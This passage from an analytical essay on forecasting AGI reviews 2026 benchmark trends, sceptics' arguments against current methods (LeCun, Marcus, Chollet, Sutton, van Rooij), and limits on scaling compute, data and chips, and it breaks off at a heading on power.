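On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The frontier rose by about 9.4 points a year over the first 21 months and 14.1 over the next 21. Epoch AI's analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change to April 2024 and finds a larger difference, from roughly 8 points a year before to about 15 after. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has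 risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's latest estimate is 14. Progress on this scale clearly sped up around 2024, but it is doubtful that it has sped up again since.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leaders. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

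Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has steps that always stand for equal gains in ability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This is a more fundamental problem for any claim that progress has doubled in speed. The ECI's steps are equal only if one accepts the formula above. A different curve could fit the same scores and change the distances between models. That would not change the models' order or the fact that they are improving, but it might change the estimate that progress is "90% faster".

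### FrontierMath and faulty tests

The steepest rise on a hard benchmark came on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which contains its most difficult, research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those corrections can't account for much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original 50 problems impossible to get right, the two or three solved in 2025 would have been out of 29 sound problems, a score of about 9%. The rise from 9% to 97.6% is still very large, and a benchmark that was supposed to last for years can no longer distinguish between leading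 models.

Contamination is harder to rule out than a wrong answer key. A model may have been trained on the test problems, or close copies of them, and can then score well from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Correct code could therefore fail on up to 16% of the benchmark, so a score well above 84% may partly reflect memorization or good guesses about what the tests accept.

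Benchmarks are biased towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI can correct a wrong answer and METR can discard a broken task, but they can't easily remove this bias. Developers also use automatic marking to train models by reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does.

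### Benchmarks beside real work

The best data on how agents perform outside benchmarks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

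A curve of METR's type through each month's two points, treating them as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives a rough horizon for this work:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 55 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve fitted to only two points is uncertain, especially for tasks much shorter than three hours, but Naam gets nearly the same result from the fuller data, with 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Employees may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

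Naam compares those 16 minutes with an 80% horizon on METR's scale that he infers from the ECI, and finds a 33-fold gap. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the codebase may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a roughly threefold gap, which messier instructions and stricter standards could plausibly explain. His figures therefore don't show that METR's measurements are wrong, only that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean two days of an experienced employee's work.

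In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on work done by Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Studies of programmers' output show large gains that shrink on the way to a finished product. He and colleagues found that authored code changes roughly doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This is what one should expect if writing code is a modest part of the job. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same:

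0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the old time

Releases would then come about 30% more often (1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3). But AI could also speed up testing, review and planning, which would raise that limit.

Research is the hardest case to score. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models have appeared since. The cases are still useful because people who knew the problem well judged the work as a whole, which almost no benchmark involves.

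### From test scores to AGI

METR's tasks are most relevant to the automated coder, the system that could replace an AI company's whole programming staff. They are much less relevant to the expert panel's AGI, which must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon is 40 hours in software but a thousand times shorter in some part of a lawyer's job, it is only 2.4 minutes in that part. This variation matters because the panel's definition depends on the occupation where AI performs worst. High-level machine intelligence also includes physical work, which none of these measures covers.

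Rising scores are better evidence against claims about what AI can't do than they are of how much is left. Anyone who said in 2025 that models of this kind would not solve research-level mathematics problems within a few years was wrong, and flaws in the tests don't change that. But the same family of models was still failing at ordinary office work when it had no FrontierMath problems left to solve, so a full score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how close AGI is. Reliability on untidy tasks would be a better measure, and at OpenAI the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time seems to have grown by only a few minutes since March.

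## Arguments that existing methods will fall short

Most researchers the AAAI surveyed in 2025 doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI. Several well-known critics have explained why they share that doubt. Most of these critics think AGI is possible but that today's systems lack something it needs. If they are right, dates extrapolated from present trends are probably too early.

### LeCun on text and the physical world

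Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end and has left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he argued that machines have found language easy and the physical world hard, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it.

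LeCun also compares how much data a language model and a child take in. In an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* describes, he says that a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each, which makes 60 terabytes. With 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, the figure is 90 terabytes, and he rounds this to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

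16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has seen about as much data as a large language model is trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because bytes measure the volume of data, not how much can be learned from it. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of work into a few megabytes. Children blind from birth miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and still grow up with full human intelligence, although they learn about objects through touch and movement. Many leading models train on images as well as text, so a limit on text alone wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

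LeCun's more important objection is to predicting the next token. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite, but there is no such list for the next second of a video. Most of a video's detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is also unpredictable and unimportant. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that ignores this detail. An encoder reduces camera input to a short summary. A predictor takes the summary and a possible action, and estimates the next summary. A planner then uses the predictor to test many actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot with such a system could compare several ways of putting a cup on a shelf before moving its arm.

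In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) points out that a large enough neural network can in principle represent a world model. LeCun's claim must therefore be that a network can't learn one from the available data, and only experiments can settle that. LeCun now grants that language models do well in coding and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are more predictable.

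How much LeCun's argument affects a forecast depends on the forecast's threshold for AGI. The automated coder or the expert panel's AGI could arrive even if he is completely right about robots, but a long delay in robotics would also delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### Whether errors compound

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that any model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers, because errors compound as they do for agents that work in many steps. If each step is 99% accurate, the chance that an answer is still correct is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000.

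This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. If it reviewed each step and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, it would get through 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. Checking the finished answer can help just as much. If each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, five independent attempts have a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵) of including at least one success, and a reliable checker can pick it out. Software tests and programs that verify proofs are such checkers, which probably helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in programming and mathematics.

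Reasoning models directly test LeCun's assumption. To be right half the time after writing 10,000 tokens, a model can make a fatal mistake only about once in 14,000 tokens (10,000 ÷ ln 2). Reasoning models often write a wrong step, notice it and start again, and on hard problems they tend to do better when developers let them write more. LeCun's arithmetic implies that they should do worse, so his argument has failed as a claim about every model that writes token by token.

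The argument still applies to work that nobody can easily check. A model that misinterprets a task will probably make the same mistake when it reviews its work, and five attempts may all fail in the same way. This may partly explain why the models METR tested did worse on open-ended tasks.

### Marcus on unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on others. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. It then copied new even numbers correctly but got the last digit of odd numbers wrong.

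The network failed because backpropagation corrects each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last input was always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it never changed, and the network learned to output 0 in that position. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbolic rules with variables, such as "return x, whatever x is", in addition to neural networks.

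François Chollet, who created a widely used neural network library, gives a more recent example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A network trained on ImageNet's photographs will label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard, because its training photographs included no such sofas.

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a problem unlike anything in it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, instead tested reasoning models on longer versions of familiar puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.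 Marcus treated the paper as strong support for his view.

According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), a critique soon blamed the experiment's design, because some answers were longer than the models could write and some of the other puzzles had no solution. The critique also reported that models could write a short program to solve the fifteen-disc puzzle. A third paper argued that writing such a program is a different ability from carrying out thousands of moves.

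A collapse in accuracy doesn't show that the models lacked the rule. A model that had the rule but made an uncorrected error on one move in a thousand would solve the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). It would almost never solve the puzzle with fifteen discs.

In practice, a model can avoid the problem by writing and running a program. Marcus could reasonably count this in his favour, because a program is a set of symbolic rules. But he has also argued that developers need to build symbolic machinery into AI systems, and a network that writes its own programs seems to be evidence against that.

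Marcus's claim that language models are unreliable has held up better. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that in January 2025 Marcus pointed to their failure at basic fact-checking. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time hardly grew between March and October 2026. Marcus's predictions about AI companies' finances are a separate matter, since how well a product works doesn't by itself determine whether it sells or makes money.

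### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet thinks researchers often confuse intelligence with skill. A developer can give a program almost any skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge, as chess programs showed, but the program may still be unable to learn anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

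By this standard, a language model can look more intelligent than it is. Chollet argues in his textbook that when a model seems to pick up a task from a few examples, it is reusing one of the millions of small functions it memorised in training. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to contain problems where memory would be of little use.

In the first two versions, each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains the outline of a shape, and the second shows the same shape with its inside coloured yellow. The new grid contains two closed outlines and one with a gap. The correct answer colours the insides of the two closed outlines yellow and leaves the third unchanged. Most people see this almost at once, without being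 told that gaps matter.

The third version consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

| Version | Launch | Leading AI scores near launch | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
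| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Results on the first version of Chollet's ARC test supported his view for five years. Language models grew much larger between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, but their scores rose only from 0% to about 5%. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% within the test's spending limit, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new problems as earlier GPT models could not. He had been right that larger pretrained models would not be enough, but the missing ability came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which are now standard methods.

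Scores on the third version rose much faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%, all with ARC Prize's standard set-up.

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Astra's best score with that harness was 99.9%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6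 Sol from the same two features. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, but ARC Prize's figure for that model is still 30.16%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, instead of with the comparable 62.7%.

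However, the 99.9% figure is more useful for judging whether existing methods can solve such problems. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and developers can let a model do the same with ordinary software. The Standard harness seems to partly measure how well a model takes notes. Astra scored 35.2% there with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, which would be strange if the test measured only reasoning.

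ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its expectation was wrong for frontier models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules.

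ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This is consistent with its definition of AGI, which covers every skill a person can learn.

Counting the actions taken in a game leaves out earlier experience, which Chollet's original definition also includes. Astra had trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years before playing each game, but people also bring years of experience with objects, mazes and other games. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so it is unclear whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's full definition.

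### Sutton and Karpathy on learning from experience

A person gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Rich Sutton considers this a basic flaw. People often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of scaling, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models are not the kind of system he had in mind. He argued that they learn to imitate what people have written, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. He wants systems that have goals and keep learning for as long as they run.

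Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel a milder version of this criticism a month later. He thought AGI was about a decade away, partly because a user can't tell a model something once and expect it to remember. He considered this and the other missing abilities difficult but solvable, so his argument supports a later date rather than Sutton's conclusion that a different kind of system is needed.

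Developers have a good reason to stop training a model before they release it, because new training can destroy what a network has already learned. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a network with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned task A, in which the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. If it is then trained only on task B, in which the inputs (1, 0) should give 3, only w₁ changes, because the second input is 0. Once w₁ rises to 3, the network gets task B right, but its answer to task A is 3 + 1 = 4.

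Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and the network could have learned them if it had been trained on both together. Developers avoid forgetting in much the same way, by mixing old examples with new ones. This takes a lot of computation for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and it is impractical to do every time a user corrects a mistake.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. In one series, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network without middle layers. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units prevented the decline.

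Researchers have made some progress on getting language models to learn continually. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory slots and changed only those that a new fact used unusually heavily. After learning new facts, the model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, up from about 33% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it forgot earlier ones. Both experiments tested learning from short factual texts, which is much easier to test than learning from months of experience in a job.

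AI products mostly avoid the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and storing notes outside it. Better access to its earlier work helped raise Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, which is good evidence that this kind of memory can matter a great deal. But the games are short compared with a job. If a model can consult a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, and a job produces 30,000 words of messages, documents and code a day, the space is full after 25 working days. After that, the model has to rely on summaries or searches of older material.

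Sutton and Karpathy are right that present models don't learn on the job as people do. It is less clear whether AGI requires this. An AI company can collect experience from millions of conversations and use it to train the next model a few months later. This process is slow, but it gives one system more experience than any employee could get. It would not help much with a customer's private codebase, which the company may never see.

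### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet base their arguments on how particular systems behave. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have a mathematical proof that covers every present and future method of machine learning. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that AGI is possible in principle. But they argue that training a system to think like a human would take an astronomical amount of time or data, so any system developers build in the next few decades will be "at best" a decoy.

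They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects pairs of situations and human behaviours and wants a program that behaves like a person. They write each situation as a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex the situations are. Her working conditions are much better than any real engineer's:

- Her data contain no errors, and she can draw as many examples as she has time for.
- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
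- A suitable program exists that fits in her computer's memory and runs quickly.
- She needs only a small chance of finding a program that does slightly better than random guessing.

The required margin over guessing can be as small as 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if n is 100, d is 2 and one of two possible behaviours is human-like, a program only needs to be right 50.01% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues then use a known result about another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, somebody supplies examples with yes-or-no labels and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable, which means that no method can do it in a reasonable time as the problem grows. (Like most such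 results, this depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions.)

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than guessing, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. She would then have solved an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

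*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The contradiction arises only if Ingenia's method works on every set of examples that a computer can generate quickly, including scrambled codes designed to have no pattern anyone can learn. But she only needs it to work on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

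He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet's photographs. Nothing in the proof changes, so it would also show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but AlexNet learned to in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair their proof by showing that human behaviour includes patterns no machine can learn. They might argue, for example, that people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles its input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include those written steps, the pattern becomes easier to learn. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would first need an exact definition of "human-like".

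The success of language models is further evidence against applying the theorem to people. Writing is a human behaviour, and language models predict the next word far better than guessing, which is all Ingenia's standard requires. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the standard has to be met in situations of any complexity, and that text is only a small part of human behaviour. That reply would be reasonable, but it would need evidence about human behaviour that the proof does not contain. Without that evidence, the theorem is not a reason to change a forecast of AGI.

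### Which arguments have survived

Sceptics have done worst when they named a specific task that language models would never manage. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argued that this was beyond any system trained only on text. Guerzhoy points to GPT-3, released the same year, as evidence against them. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun claimed that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

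These failures are a good reason to distrust new claims that language models will never do some particular thing. They are weaker evidence against the general arguments behind such claims, partly because people remember the most embarrassing predictions. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments, when he states them precisely, become claims that a system can't learn something from a feasible amount of data. Such a claim can be true of one model but false of a later one that has more data or uses it better.

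LeCun's argument about the physical world, Marcus's about reliability and Karpathy's about learning on the job have not been refuted so far, but experiments could settle all three. A robot trained mainly by next-token prediction that could do ordinary housework in unfamiliar homes would be strong evidence against LeCun's argument. Researchers could test Karpathy's argument by giving an agent a job for six months and checking whether it still repeated mistakes its manager had corrected in the first week.

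Chollet's definition requires that AI be able to learn every skill a person can, but no present test can settle whether it could, because a test can only cover some of those skills. Van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion is also hard to test, because they hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not examined it critically enough. They could therefore explain away almost any success. Bender and Koller's more general claim, that a system cannot in principle learn meaning from text alone, may also be compatible with anything the system does.

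Sceptics also say that AGI needs a new idea. Like predictions about scaling, this claim can be tested only if both sides first agree on a list of existing methods. For late 2026, a fair list would include transformers, pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning, training on images, and software that lets a model run programs and keep notes. A new idea would then be a component that is not on the list but is necessary for AGI. Developers could test whether a component is necessary by removing it and using ten times as much computation for everything else. If the system still fell short of the agreed threshold for AGI, the sceptics would have been right that existing methods were not enough.

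For each critic to be right, the missing component must also be the one he proposed. LeCun proposes a model that predicts summaries of the world and plans with them, so adding video to an ordinary next-token predictor would not count. Marcus proposes symbolic rules built in by developers, so programs that a network wrote for itself would not be enough. Sutton proposes a system whose parameters keep changing as it learns from its own actions. If a next-token predictor reached AGI only after developers enabled it to keep learning in this way, Sutton would be right about the missing component, but LeCun would be wrong that language models are a dead end.

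## Whether compute, data and power can keep growing

Even if existing methods are enough to reach AGI, developers will probably have to scale them up much further, which takes more chips, text and electricity every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four to six) and 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies have published little about how they trained later models, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend has held.

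### Chips, months and money

A run's computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the number of chips and about a third to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. Because the three factors multiply, these are shares of the logarithm. At fivefold growth a year, they come to

5^0.40 × 5^0.33 × 5^0.27 ≈ 1.9 × 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 5

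Each year a developer uses 1.9 times as many chips for 1.7 times as long, and each chip is 1.5 times as fast. This breakdown is rough, since Epoch AI's direct measurement shows that training runs have lengthened by a factor of only 1.4 a year since 2020.

Training runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who trains one model for years is stuck with old methods, and a rival who starts later with better ones may finish first. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about three or three and a half times a year, unless developers added chips faster, which costs money.

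If training runs use 1.9 times as many chips for 1.7 times as long each year, and the price of a chip stays the same, their cost roughly triples every year. A $1 billion run that triples in cost each year reaches $243 billion after five years and $2.2 trillion after seven. After ten it would cost $59 trillion, about twice the yearly output of the United States. Growth in training spending must therefore slow to roughly the economy's growth rate, probably within a decade.

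Spending is still growing about this fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is rising fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Three more years at that rate would take Anthropic's annual spending from $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so revenue can pay for part of the growth, but no company has ever had revenue on that scale.

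### The 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, as large an increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The forecast is about what is technically possible, not whether anyone will pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it would take. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each limit would allow, assuming that one developer could obtain only 10–40% of the available chips and of the power for widely spread data centres.

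| Limit | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the network | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

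The industry uses the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. The delays in the last row arise because data have to pass through a network's layers in order, and each adjustment to the weights has to wait for the one before. Developers can process more text per adjustment, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps little. This limit won't matter before 2030.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that level in spring 2029. At fourfold growth they would reach it in late 2029, and at 2.5-fold growth not until 2032. A similar slowdown has happened before. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tentatively attributes it to developers needing large dedicated clusters of chips once runs passed about 10²² FLOP.

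Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, also concludes that scaling will probably continue through 2030. It adds little independent support because it comes from the same organisation as the first forecast.

### Text

As training runs get larger, the text they need grows more slowly than the computation. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of C FLOP needs about √(C ÷ 0.3) tokens, which is about 820 trillion for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

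In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for poor-quality pages and for training on good ones several times. By the same formula, 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a seventh of the size Epoch AI forecast. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Their 2022 version had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could replace much of the edited text they had counted on.

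Epoch AI estimated a larger supply partly because it counted images, audio and video, which it thought could triple the available data. The tripling may overstate their value for office work, because it is unclear how much a model learns about law or chemistry from a video.

Models can also write their own training data. This works best where a program can throw out the wrong answers, as in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning produces new data with every attempt, but it also depends on answers that can be checked. A shortage of human text should therefore do the most harm in subjects where programs can't check answers. Such a shortage had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026, judging by the fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity that year.

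### Chips and memory

Epoch AI expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, a leading maker of this memory, expects the current shortage to last through 2030. But supply can grow quickly even during a shortage, if demand stays ahead of it. SK Hynix also benefits when customers expect a long shortage and order early.

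The supply of AI chips has kept growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips.

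The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 590 million in January 2030, and one developer with 10–40% of it would have 59 to 230 million. If the total only doubles each year, the same share would still be 24 to 96 million. By Epoch AI's figures, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 22 million, so the forecast for chips looks sound even with some slowdown.

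Developers could also put that many chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 was about to open with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. At that pace, the largest site would pass 22 million H100 equivalents in the spring of 2029.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their use grows fourfold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, their share will rise by a factor of 1.6 each year, and a 25% share would pass 100% in three years. Their growth would have to slow before then, perhaps well before, because Google and Meta need chips too. Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens from finished models seems to be growing much faster than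 the capacity to produce them, which gives companies a reason to sell computing time instead of using it for training.

### Power

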